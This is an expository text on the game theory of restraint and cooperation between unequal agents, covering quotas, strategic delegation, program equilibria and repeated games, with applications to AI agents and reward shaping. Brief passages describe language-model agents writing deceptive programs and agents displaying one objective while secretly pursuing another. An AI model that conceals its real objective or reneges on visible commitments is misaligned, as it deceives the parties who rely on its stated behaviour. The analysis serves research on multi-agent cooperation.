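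A strong agent may gain nothing from a rule that raises the group's total payoff. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry* (2026), one player has priority when both choose the same resource. If that player leaves, the other gets exclusive use of the resource and the player who left gets zero from it. The player with priority has no reason to leave, even in the cases where exclusive use would be better for the two together.

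### Quotas and productive fishermen

Fisheries provide the best-known real case. Johnson and Libecap (1982) studied the overcrowded Texas shrimp fishery and argued that the more productive fishermen would oppose uniform quotas. In Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's summary of the reasoning (*Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons*, 1996), each fisherman gains the same amount from reduced crowding, but more productive fishermen lose more from being held to a quota. Quotas tailored to each fisherman would avoid this, but Johnson and Libecap thought they would require too much information, and that payments between fishermen would be too hard to administer.

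A numerical example in *8.2 The distributive effects of regulating common property*, a book section from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a result similar to that of the two harvesters. One user of a shared resource values its use twice as highly as the other. Without regulation, this more efficient user gets a payoff of 0.52 and the other gets 0.06. The uniform quota with the highest total payoff lowers the first to 0.32 and raises the second to 0.09, so the total falls from 0.58 to 0.41.

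If the regulator can set a separate limit for each user, the less efficient user loses instead. The total payoff is highest when that user is shut out, which gives payoffs of 1 and 0 and corresponds to the last row of the harvester table. A policy that is "good for the group" can therefore sacrifice either user, depending on the instrument and how the group's benefit is measured. This conflict arises only when the users differ by a fairly large amount. When they are nearly alike (values of 2 and 1.8), separate limits benefit both, raising their payoffs from 0.29 and 0.17 to 0.38 and 0.23.

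How large a quota reduction can be before somebody loses is a question that Ambec and Sebi (2010), in *The distributional impact of common-pool resource regulations*, answer exactly. Their fishermen all have the same capacity, but some pay more than others per unit of effort. A uniform quota reduces total effort from X₀ to X₁ and the total catch from F(X₀) to F(X₁). With the price of fish set at 1, nobody loses if and only if

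(F(X₀) − F(X₁)) / (X₀ − X₁) ≤ c_min,

where c_min is the unit cost of the most efficient fisherman. The left side is the catch lost per unit of effort withdrawn. Each fisherman loses that much revenue per unit and saves their own cost, so those with low costs have the least to save.

Suppose a quota cuts each fisherman's effort from 10 units to 8, and less crowding raises the catch per unit from 5 to 5.5. Each fisherman's revenue falls from 50 to 44, a loss of 3 for each unit of effort given up. If a fisherman's costs are 4 per unit, his profit rises from 10 to 12, but if they are 1 per unit, it falls from 40 to 36. The strong harvester is in a worse position than the low-cost fisherman because it has no costs to save, and the cap of 3 cuts only its effort while the weak harvester expands.

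In the example, the quota cuts the efficient fisherman's lead from 30 to 24, which is still a large lead. Ambec and Sebi count both the smaller gap and the remaining lead in the quota's favour. A low-cost fisherman may have trained hard and bought a better boat, which deserves some reward, or may simply have been born into a family with money. An owner who paid for a faster agent could likewise claim to deserve part of its advantage. But that argument is about how strict the rule should be, and it doesn't give the owner a selfish reason to accept one.

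Both harvesters would accept limits of 4.5 and 1.5, but setting limits by strength requires knowing which harvester is stronger. FAO reports a result by the economist John Roemer that when skills and preferences are private information, no allocation mechanism can simultaneously be efficient, leave everyone better off than under free access, and hold as a Nash equilibrium. Achieving efficiency would therefore hurt someone, who would veto the scheme if allowed to.

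Uncertainty about who is strong can also lead people to oppose a rule that would benefit them. In another example from FAO, 100 users earn 10 each. A reform would exclude 40 of them and raise the income of the remaining 60 to 20. Thirty users know that they will stay. The other seventy are competing for thirty places, so each expects 30/70 × 20, or about 8.6, which is less than the current 10, and votes no. Once the reform is in force, all sixty who remain would vote to keep it. Owners are in much the same position if they must decide before training has shown which agents are fast.

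### When the strong agent wants restraint

Strong agents don't always resist reward shaping that helps the group. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the group member with the largest stake in a shared good has the most reason to provide it, even if no one else contributes. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan examine this idea in a model with two fishers and two seasons. Fish left after the first season multiply by a factor G, and in the second season each fisher catches a share s of the stock, equal to their share of the total fishing capacity.

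Suppose the other fisher is holding back. Taking one fish now gains 1, and costs sG next season. A fisher therefore holds back if

sG ≥ 1, that is, s ≥ 1/G.

If the stock triples between seasons, a fisher with 80% of the capacity gives up 2.4 future fish for every fish taken now, so they wait. A fisher with 20% gives up only 0.6, so they start fishing. Here the stronger party, the one with more boats, complies while the weaker one free-rides.

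The participation condition holds for both fishers. If they would otherwise empty the fishery in the first season, waiting triples each fisher's catch. The rule makes the resource grow without changing the shares, whereas the cap of 3 worked mainly by changing them.

Even here, more inequality can hurt the fish. Both fishers hold back when each has at least 1/G of the capacity. If the smaller fisher's share falls below that, he defects. Further inequality then helps the fish, because the defector has fewer boats and does less damage. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan describe the relation between inequality and efficiency as U-shaped.

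*The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management* (Baland and Platteau, 1999) similarly distinguishes voluntary contributions from schemes that regulate everyone. Better-endowed users contribute more when contributions are voluntary, although the effect of inequality on the final outcome is ambiguous. Under regulation, inequality tends to make the available schemes less acceptable. Fairness-oriented shaping mostly resembles the regulated schemes, since its purpose is to change who gets what.

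### The apple experiment

Sun and colleagues put a strong agent in this position in the second of their 2019 experiments, an apple simulation on a 20 × 20 grid. Four agents always trained on the diminishing reward. The fifth, a strong agent that could gather twice as fast as a weak one, trained on either the diminishing reward or its ordinary reward. Each result is an average over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, after 30,000 episodes of training.

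Without any boycott, the agents collected the following numbers of apples. The group totals are calculated from the averages, assuming the four compliant agents were all weak.

| | Each weak agent | Strong agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 796.2 | 887.2 | 4,072 |
| Strong agent defects | 795.5 | 1,110.0 | 4,292 |

The compliance condition fails because the strong agent gains 222.8 apples, or 25%, by defecting. In a companion experiment, where the agents were equally capable and the rule instead limited how many apples an agent could take at once, a lone defector gained only about 8%. The difference in rules may explain part of this gap, but the gap is consistent with Sun and colleagues' remark that strong agents have more motive to cheat.

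They also emphasise how much the gap between strong and weak agents widens, from 81.0 apples when everyone complies to 314.5 when the strong agent defects. The 81.0 seems to be a slip, since 887.2 minus 796.2 is 91.0, but the gap still more than triples.

When the strong agent defects, the group collects 220 more apples, about 5%, and the weak agents lose 0.7 apples each, which could easily be noise. The measured case for the rule therefore rests on equality, which is 0.98 with full compliance and 0.94 when the strong agent defects. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the strong agent having less. If welfare means the sum of returns, this isn't a social dilemma in Willis and colleagues' sense, because the strong agent's compliance lowers that sum.

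The weak agents don't starve in either run. They might do worse if all five agents dropped the shaping, which would make the rule look better.

The experiment also doesn't test the participation condition, because it includes no run in which nobody complies. The rule leaves the strong agent worse off if that agent would collect more than 887.2 apples without it. If the weak agents' shaping makes little difference to the strong agent, it would collect about 1,110 apples without the rule, so the rule reduces its return by a fifth. For the rule to benefit the strong agent, the weak agents would have to take more than 222.8 apples from it once they stopped holding back. That seems like a lot for slower agents, but it is possible in a crowded game.

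The 2018 experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer to a test because they compared games with and without the shaping. Wherever the weaker agent gained and the total fell, the stronger agent must have collected less, so the participation condition failed for it. Sun and colleagues report the results as bar charts without exact returns, so we can tell that the stronger agent lost in these cases but not reliably how much.

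A third experiment from 2019 suggests that a rule can leave even equally capable agents worse off. Ten agents played under the limit on apples taken at once. Eight always complied, and the other two could each comply or defect. Without a boycott, the two collected 728.1 apples each if both complied and 844.2 each if both defected. If only one defected, it collected 935.0 and the other collected 677.4. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, but here the pair also does better when both defect than when both comply.

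Sun and colleagues reply that breaking the limit brings short-term gains but harms long-term sustainability. The returns don't show this harm, and longer episodes might not either, because a new tree appears elsewhere when an over-harvested one dies. The results also don't test the participation condition, because eight agents restrain their harvesting in every case, and the two defectors may be doing well only because of them.

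### Stronger and weaker language models

Agents built on large language models can be strong in other ways, such as by controlling access to a resource or by bargaining well. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language-model agents drew on a common pool. When they had equal power, they shared it almost evenly, with equality scores between 0.978 and 1. Giving one agent a dominant position lowered equality by an average of 4.1% in the mildest setting and 20.5% in the harshest.

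Models differ widely around these averages. In the harshest setting, a dominant agent running on GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of the remaining pool, while one running on o3 took 20.5%, so power alone evidently doesn't determine how much a strong agent takes. An owner whose agent already leaves most of the pool to others would lose little by accepting a limit. The limit is meant for the agents that take the most, and their owners would lose the most by accepting it.

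A stronger agent can also earn more by bargaining better. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), language models negotiated over several rounds how to divide a sum. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 when it made the proposals to the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. A rule requiring near-equal splits would greatly reduce that payoff.

Stronger models also seem less likely to accept a bad rule by mistake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models in a supply-chain bargaining game in which the two sides had different information. The least capable tier accepted agreements that left them worse off than no deal about ten times as often as the upper tiers. If the two harvesters were such models and negotiated their own rule, the strong one would probably notice that 18 is less than 25, while the weak one would be more likely to agree to something against its own interest.

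## When others can see what an agent is built to pursue

The owners in the previous section were considering a rule that all of them would adopt. An owner could also adopt a restrained objective alone and make it public, hoping that the other agents' responses will make up for the loss.

For the strong harvester, this hope fails. The weak harvester's best reply to an effort of x is (9 − x)/2, so if the strong one is visibly bound to x, its return is

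x(12 − x − (9 − x)/2) = 7.5x − x²/2.

| Strong harvester's effort | Weak harvester's reply | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 22 | 6.25 |
| 5 (no commitment) | 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | **28.1** | 0.6 |

Committing to an effort of 4 lowers the strong harvester's payoff by 3, just as a cap of 4 would, because the weak harvester increases its effort in response. The strong harvester does best by committing to 7.5, which leaves the weak one with almost nothing. The owner could produce this commitment by adding a bonus of 3.75 per unit of effort to the strong harvester's training reward, which is reward shaping in the greedy direction. This benefits the strong harvester only if the weak one notices and reduces its effort. If the weak one kept its effort at 2, the strong one would get just 18.75 from an effort of 7.5.

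### Owners and their managers

Economists worked out this logic in the 1980s for firms whose owners hire managers, under the name of strategic delegation. John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner who wants only profit can earn more of it by hiring a manager with a different goal. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, let each of two owners choose a weight a and pay the manager for increasing

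a × profit + (1 − a) × sales revenue.

When the weight a is below 1, the manager counts only part of the firm's costs and produces more than a profit-maximiser would. Each manager knows the other's contract before deciding how much to produce. If the firms compete in quantities, the rival's best reply to a more aggressive manager is to produce less, so both owners choose a weight below 1. The owners are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because two equal firms earn 28% less than if both had paid their managers for profit alone.

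The harvesters also compete in quantities, but they are unequal, and this changes who loses. If both owners can add a visible bonus for effort, the strong harvester's effort ends up at 7.2 and the weak one's at 1.2, with returns of 25.9 and 0.7. The strong harvester does slightly better than the 25 it earned when neither had a bonus, but only because the gap between them is large. If the weak harvester's effort cost 2 per unit instead of 3, both would lose. *A note on managerial delegation with asymmetric and convex costs* (2015) finds the same pattern for firms whose unit costs rise with output. Both owners delegate, and the more efficient firm gains only if its cost advantage is large enough.

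The result reverses when firms with different products compete on price. If one firm raises its price, the other's best reply is to raise its own. Owners therefore penalise their managers for sales, prices go up, and both firms earn more. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast, with quantity competition moving towards perfect competition and price competition towards collusion. A visibly restrained objective thus pays when the others answer restraint with restraint. (The firms' customers pay for it, so the benefit to "the group" depends on leaving them out.)

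The other side also has to be able to respond. Fershtman and Judd point out that an owner who orders a manager to produce a fixed quantity prevents the rival from influencing that manager. Similarly, a weak harvester hard-coded to an effort of 2 would not respond to the strong harvester's bonus, so the strong one could do no better than 5. Owners avoid such orders when demand is uncertain, because they want managers who can adapt to it. As the number of competitors grows, the distortion in managers' incentives shrinks and owners go back to rewarding plain profit.

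### Which objectives spread

An objective can also spread without anyone choosing it strategically, for instance if owners copy the agents that earn the most. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) studied populations in which types with higher real payoffs become more common. They proved that in almost every game with continuous choices, almost any kind of distortion of a player's objective raises the player's real payoff at some degree, if others can observe it. That degree may be negative, meaning that a little spite helps a player when a little altruism would hurt.

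In the example of the two harvesters, an effort of 5 puts the strong harvester at the top of its return curve, so a small change barely lowers its return. Going up to 5.1 would lower it by 0.01 if the weak harvester did nothing. But the weak harvester cuts back by 0.05, which raises the strong one's return by about 0.26. As the change gets smaller, the loss shrinks with the square of the change, while the gain from the other's response shrinks only in proportion to it.

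Heifetz and colleagues work through a game in which each player chooses an effort xᵢ and earns (A − b xⱼ − xᵢ) xᵢ. Each player also overestimates what a unit of its own effort brings in by some amount τ. When b is positive the players get in each other's way, as the harvesters do, and when b is negative each one's effort helps the other. The population converges on

τ = b²A / (4 + 2b − b²),

which is positive in both cases. With A = 10 and b = 0.5, this overconfidence lowers each player's payoff from 16 to 15.5, but with b = −0.5 it raises it from 44.4 to 46.3. The bias makes everyone work harder, and the game determines whether the others suffer or benefit from it.

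How much of the bias survives depends on how visible it is. In the game with b = 0.5, if players can see each other's objectives in only half of their encounters, the surviving bias is about half as large. If they never can, it disappears, and players who pursue only their own payoff take over. An agent might display a useful objective while secretly pursuing its real payoff, but if there is no penalty for this, others will ignore the display. Heifetz and colleagues therefore add a penalty of c times the square of the gap between the displayed bias and the real one. A real bias then survives, but agents exaggerate it by a factor of 1 + 1/(4c), or 25% when c is 1.

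In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can spread when players see each other's preferences. Suppose everyone defects and earns 1, and a few newcomers cooperate with anyone they recognise as their own kind but defect against everyone else. They earn 1 against the old population and 3 among themselves, so they spread. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that an equilibrium may become unstable even if players only rarely see each other's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, replies that this requires players to see them clearly. When the signal is almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which any player would strictly lose by switching remains stable, however often the signal arrives. For AI agents, this suggests that occasional thorough inspections may matter more than constant vague assurances.

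### A single prosocial agent

In some games, an agent also benefits from caring about its partner even though the partner never inspects its objective. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and a safe alternative such as foraging. Suppose each player gets 4 if both hunt, 0 for hunting alone, and 3 for foraging whatever the other does. The game then has two equilibria, one where both hunt and one where both forage, and both players prefer the first.

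A selfish player who thinks the partner will hunt with probability p expects 4p from hunting, so it hunts only if p is above 0.75. Now let the player give equal weight to both payoffs. When one player hunts and the other forages, the average is 1.5, so hunting is better if

4p + 1.5(1 − p) > 1.5p + 3(1 − p),

that is, if p is above 0.375. More generally, if the player puts a weight w on the partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own, the threshold is 0.75(1 − w).

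The lower threshold matters because learning agents adjust to each other. If two selfish agents each start out half-confident that the other will hunt, both forage, each sees the other foraging, and their confidence falls further. A prosocial agent with the same confidence hunts. If its partner becomes confident enough to join in before the prosocial agent gives up hunting, each gets 4 instead of 3, so the prosocial agent's own return rises even without counting its concern for the partner.

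In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proved that making either player in a two-player stag hunt more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. They then trained pairs of agents on a simple stag hunt in which joint hunting earned a reward of 2 and foraging earned 1. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though it did not guarantee success.

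With five agents, the results depended on which agents played together. When four agents each played only with a fifth at the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that the whole group would hunt. When everyone played with everyone, a single agent had little influence. In another game, where the lowest effort among the five determined the success of a joint project, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial.

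The effect carried over to some games that agents had to learn from images. In one, a young plant gave a point to whoever picked it, while a ripe plant gave both players two points. A prosocial agent that waited for plants to ripen made it easier for the other agent to learn to wait. But a single prosocial agent helped little in a game where a stag chased the nearer agent. Early in training, the chased agent usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

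The shaping that Perera and colleagues use in energy markets likewise steers agents towards a better equilibrium. It depends only on total demand and prices, which every agent can observe, so no household has to reveal its own costs.

These results partly answer the objection that adopting prosocial rewards may be irrational for a self-interested agent. In a stag hunt, adopting them can serve the agent's own interest, but only if its partner can learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that in a social dilemma, the partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

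The harvester example shows how much an agent can lose this way. If the strong harvester gives the weak one's return the same weight as its own, its best effort is 6 − y. With the weak harvester's best reply, both efforts settle at 3, as they did under the designer's cap. The strong harvester again loses 7, and even the combined return, which it is now trying to maximise, falls by 2.

### Agents that read each other's programs

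A visible objective would be more useful to the strong harvester if it could make its own restraint depend on the other harvester's. Suppose each owner submits a program instead of an effort, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither owner can gain by submitting a different one.

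In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. The game lasts only one round and needs no outside authority to punish anyone, but the players have to trust whatever runs the programs. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

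The same device would make the harvesters' mild agreement self-enforcing, because neither could free-ride any longer. The strong harvester's program puts in 4.5 if the weak one's program is the agreed one, and 5 otherwise. The weak harvester's program puts in 1.5 if the strong one's program is the agreed one, and 2 otherwise. The strong harvester earns 27 by keeping to the agreement and at most 25 by submitting another program. The weak one earns 4.5 by keeping to it and at most 4 by submitting another program.

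Programs can also support much harsher bargains. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), they can sustain any achievable division that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. This minimum can be far below what a player earns without a rule. Suppose the weak harvester's program puts in 3 if the strong one's program accepts the cap of 3, and 4 otherwise. The strong harvester can earn at most 16 against an effort of 4, so it does better to accept the cap and earn 18. Carrying out the threat would do the weak harvester little harm, since it would still earn 4 if the strong one made its best reply.

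But the strong harvester's owner can write a threatening program too. If that program puts in 7.5 whatever the weak harvester does, the weak harvester's best reply is 0.75. Depending on the programs both owners write, the strong harvester's equilibrium return could be 18, 25, 27 or 28.1. Being able to read code does not determine which of these returns the owners reach, and a strong harvester's owner who can commit first would be unlikely to choose 18.

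Requiring identical code is also fragile, because two programs written by different people will differ even if both would cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses programs that respond to behaviour instead. One kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program will, and two such programs cooperate with each other. Another kind cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. The random step prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. With ε = 0.1, the chain ends after ten programs on average, and a program that always defects earns an expected 1.3 instead of 3. With three players, however, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and their number can grow without limit.

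Language models make such games more practical because they can write and read programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs to play against one another and revise them over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, some simply maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive, so readable code evidently doesn't guarantee that agents will use it honestly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, which avoids formal proofs but gives up their certainty. A program could even be a prompt that a model carries out, but then other agents have to predict what the model will do with it.

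All of this assumes that agents run the code they show. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes several counterintuitive results for agents with "full visibility" into each other's true operating procedures. Owners of trained agents can rarely offer such visibility. An owner might publish one reward function and train on another, or replace the agent after an inspection, and a neural network's source code reveals little about what it learned in training.

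Even the greedy commitment works only if the strong harvester can't secretly change it. Once the weak harvester has cut back to 0.75, the strong one would earn 31.6 by secretly cutting back from 7.5 to about 5.6. A weak harvester that expected this would not cut back so far. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers' contracts seldom change, so rivals would eventually learn each other's real incentives from repeated play. That assumption may not hold for AI agents, whose owners can change their instructions in minutes.

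## Repeated interaction and the power to retaliate

An agent that can't read another agent's code can still watch how that agent behaves and respond. The response comes too late if the two meet only once, but if they expect to meet again, an agent tempted to break an agreement has to weigh what it gains now against what the other may do to it later. Whether this deters a strong agent depends on how much the others can take from it.

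### The cost of breaking an agreement

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4. Suppose the game repeats and both players follow a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. A player who defects gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. Let δ (delta) be the weight the player puts on the next round compared with the current one. The later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), so defecting doesn't pay if

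2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

The weight can reflect patience, or simply the chance that there will be another round.

The same reasoning works for other agreements. If an agent earns R per round while everyone complies, T in a round when it alone cheats, and P per round once the agreement has collapsed, it does best to comply when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The two harvesters' mild agreement, with efforts of 4.5 and 1.5, gives these values:

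| | Complying (R) | Cheating (T) | After collapse (P) | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong harvester | 27 | 27.56 | 25 | 0.22 |
| Weak harvester | 4.5 | 5.06 | 4 | 0.53 |

Both harvesters gain 0.56 by cheating for one round. After a collapse, the strong one loses 2 per round and the weak one only 0.5, so the weak one needs more patience to keep from cheating. Neither needs much, since a slightly better than even chance of another round is enough for both.

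Retaliation is less effective at deterring cheating when detection is slow. Learning agents usually discount each time step by a factor γ, so if cheating goes unnoticed for k steps, the δ in the formula equals γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, the strong harvester has to notice the weak one's cheating within 6 steps, while the weak one has up to 14 steps to notice the strong one's.

### The floor under a strong agent's return

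The threat of going back to no rule works only on agents that prefer the rule. The economist James Friedman proved that, if the players are patient enough, this threat can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than an equilibrium of the single game. This requirement is essentially the participation condition, and the equal cap of 3 fails it because the strong harvester earns 18 under the cap and 25 without it.

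To enforce the cap, the weak harvester needs a harsher threat, and its only option is to work harder and crowd the resource. If the weak harvester's effort is y, the strong harvester can earn at most (12 − y)²/4. If the weak harvester is already at its maximum effort of 3, the strong one can secure 20.25 in every round by working at 4.5, so it won't accept 18, however patient it is.

Game theorists call this minimum a player's reservation value, or minimax payoff. It is the lowest return the others can force on a player who makes the best reply to whatever they do. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that no equilibrium can give a player less than this on average, whether or not the game repeats. Under the folk theorem, any achievable outcome above every player's reservation value can be an equilibrium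 of the repeated game if the players give enough weight to future returns.

As with the programs in the previous section, the cap becomes enforceable if the weak harvester can threaten an effort of 4, which limits the strong one's payoff to 16. Suppose the weak harvester responds to each breach by working at 4 for two rounds, after which both return to the cap. The strong harvester gains 2.25 by cheating and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so it complies if δ is at least about 0.67. The weak harvester earns 4 while punishing, although its best reply would earn 6.25, so it needs a reason to carry out the punishment. If it has one, the strong harvester will comply with the cap even though it would vote to abolish it.

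Repetition can also sustain arrangements that are much worse for the weak harvester. Suppose the strong one works at 6, allows the weak one an effort of only 0.1, and threatens to work at 9 if the weak one does more. When the strong harvester works at 9, the weak harvester can earn nothing, but the strong one gets 27, more than it earns without any rule. This arrangement is an equilibrium when δ is about 0.87 or more, and it gives the strong harvester 35.4 and the weak one 0.29. The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible between patient agents, but it gives no reason to expect restraint rather than an arrangement like this one.

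The theorem also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If both prisoners know, neither fears retaliation in the last round, so both defect in it. Their choices in the round before then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that even a small chance that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way can restore the full range of outcomes in a long game. Owners who know when a deployment will end might still want to keep the date secret.

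### Retaliating against a low-cost rival

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Two firms sell the same product to customers who will pay up to 10 per unit. One firm can make it for nothing, the other for 2. They agree to charge 10 and split the market equally, so that for each unit of total demand they earn 5 and 4. Undercutting slightly would win the whole market and double a firm's profit. If they went back to ordinary competition, the low-cost firm would sell at just under 2 and the other would sell nothing. The formula gives

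low-cost firm: δ ≥ (10 − 5)/(10 − 2) = 0.625
high-cost firm: δ ≥ (8 − 4)/(8 − 0) = 0.5.

The low-cost firm needs more patience because competition hurts it less. If its rival's costs were 6 instead of 2, the low-cost firm would earn more from competition than from the cartel and wouldn't join.

Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, objects that this difficulty depends on which punishment the firms use. The high-cost firm could instead respond to cheating by charging its rival's cost, which is 0 here. The low-cost firm then can't sell at a profit, and the high-cost firm makes no sales and loses nothing, as long as customers buy from the low-cost firm when prices are equal. With this punishment, both firms need a δ of only 0.5. The threat looks rather fragile, since the high-cost firm would lose money on any sale at that price. Miklós-Thal also finds that the agreements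 that are best for the firms remain harder to sustain when costs differ, unless one firm can pay another.

Whether weak agents can restrain a strong one therefore depends partly on the game, because crowding a strong harvester out of a resource takes a special capacity that offering a low price does not.

### When unequal players contribute to a common fund

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) treats having more to contribute and producing more with each contribution as separate kinds of strength. In each round of its game, player i receives an endowment eᵢ and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the contribution by the player's productivity rᵢ, which lies between 1 and the number of players n, and divides the fund equally among everyone. Each unit contributed gives the group more than one unit but returns less than one to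 the contributor, so nobody contributes if the game lasts only one round.

Suppose everyone contributes everything, and player i considers withholding. It would keep eᵢ and lose rᵢeᵢ/n, its own share of what its contribution produces. Its gain for the round is therefore

T − R = (1 − rᵢ/n) eᵢ.

If the others then stop contributing for good, player i is left with only its endowment. Compared with the round in which it cheated, it loses its share of everybody else's contributions:

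T − P = (1/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ.

Putting these into the formula for δ and multiplying through by n gives

δ Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼeⱼ ≥ (n − rᵢ) eᵢ.

Hauser and colleagues prove that if this condition fails for any player with an endowment, no strategy can sustain full contributions in an equilibrium where every threat is credible. Grim already uses the harshest punishment available, because the others can do nothing worse to a player than stop contributing. When δ equals 1, the condition reduces to the participation condition. So in this game, threatening to withhold contributions cannot make a net loser contribute everything, however patient the players are.

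The condition also explains why full contributions are impossible when one player is too rich. If two players each have a productivity of 1.6, this happens once one of them holds more than 80% of the total endowment, because the poorer player then has too little to withhold in return if the richer one stops contributing.

One mistake under Grim ends cooperation for ever, and in Hauser and colleagues' simulations players who occasionally made mistakes tended to settle on another strategy, Win-Stay Lose-Shift. This strategy contributes everything if all players contributed the same fraction of their endowments in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. A mistake then costs one bad round. The punishment for deliberate cheating is also milder, so the players need more patience:

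δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − P).

Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations of endowment and productivity on 218 pairs of people recruited online. Each pair was to play at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another round after the 20th and each later one. The table gives the minimum δ under each strategy, calculated from the two conditions, and the averages for the 203 pairs that finished. Surplus is the percentage by which a pair's payoffs exceeded its endowments.

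| Endowments | Productivities | Minimum δ, Grim | Minimum δ, Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Endowment contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | impossible | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | **0.23** | **0.30** | **73.5%** | **55.1%** |
| 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | impossible | impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

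When productivities are equal, giving one player three times the other's endowment triples the patience that Grim requires. In Grim's condition, the richer player's gain from withholding is (2 − 1.6) × 75 = 30, while its partner's contributions count for only 1.6 × 25 = 40. But when the richer player is also more productive, the pair needs slightly less patience than two identical players. A player with a productivity of 1.9 gets back 95% of what it contributes, so it has little to gain by withholding.

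Cooperation is impossible when the richer player is the less productive one. If both players contributed everything, the richer one would receive 72.5, less than the 75 it started with. It therefore fails the participation condition, as the strong harvester does under the cap.

The experiment fits these calculations well, especially those for Win-Stay Lose-Shift. People contributed more than 70% in the three treatments where that strategy can be an equilibrium and less than half in the other two. They played for small sums, though, and may have cared about fairness as well as money.

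In the last treatment, the poorer player matched or exceeded the fraction its partner had contributed in the previous round about 86% of the time, while the richer player did so only 45% of the time. In 12.4% of rounds, both players contributed 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's endowment and a third of the richer player's. This gives the richer player 90 and the poorer one 40, so both do better than if neither contributed, and a δ of 0.37 is enough to sustain it. The richer player has a selfish reason to accept this arrangement but not one in which both contribute everything, much as the strong harvester accepts the mild agreement but not the cap.

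Whether players should match fractions or amounts is part of the wider question of what counts as a fair return between unequal players. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) calls a strategy fair if it shares the gains in the same proportion as mutual cooperation would. If mutual cooperation earns one player 1 and the other 3, and mutual defection earns them nothing, a fair strategy keeps their payoffs in a ratio of one to three. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, enforces equal payoffs between identical players, but when the players' costs or benefits differ, fairness in this sense no longer means equal payoffs.

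### Resilient and efficient endowments

The table suggests that a designer who can choose the endowments should give more to the more productive player. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) work out how much more, and find that it depends on whether the goal is resilience or efficiency. They call an allocation resilient if it sustains full contributions at a low δ, and efficient if it gives the group a high total payoff.

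For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the most resilient split of 100 tokens is about 69 and 31. Both players then need the same δ, about 0.17, and the group's payoff is 171. If the designer knows that δ is 0.5, the most efficient split that still sustains full contributions is about 87 and 13, which raises the payoff to 182. But if δ drops even slightly below 0.5, the richer player does better to withhold. Hübner and colleagues prove that whenever resilience and efficiency conflict, the efficient allocation is the more unequal one.

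In further simulations, players gradually switched to better-paying strategies and sometimes made mistakes. With two players, payoffs were highest when the endowment split fell between the resilient split and the efficient one. The best split was closer to the resilient one when learning was noisy. With three players whose productivities were 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the best allocation gave the least productive player no endowment, though that player could still draw an equal share of the fund.

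Larger groups need more equality to be resilient. Under the most resilient allocation, the richest player's endowment divided by the poorest's is at most

(n − 1) / (n − r_max),

where r_max is the highest productivity. With ten players and a highest productivity of 2, this is 9/8, so the richest player can have at most 12.5% more than the poorest. In a large group, even a productive player gets back only a small part of what it contributes, and so loses the incentive that made it safe to give it more.

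A designer can use these results to allocate resources such as computing time or quotas. If owners bring their own resources, someone would have to persuade the richer ones to give some up, and the model includes no way to do that.

### Learning agents that reciprocate

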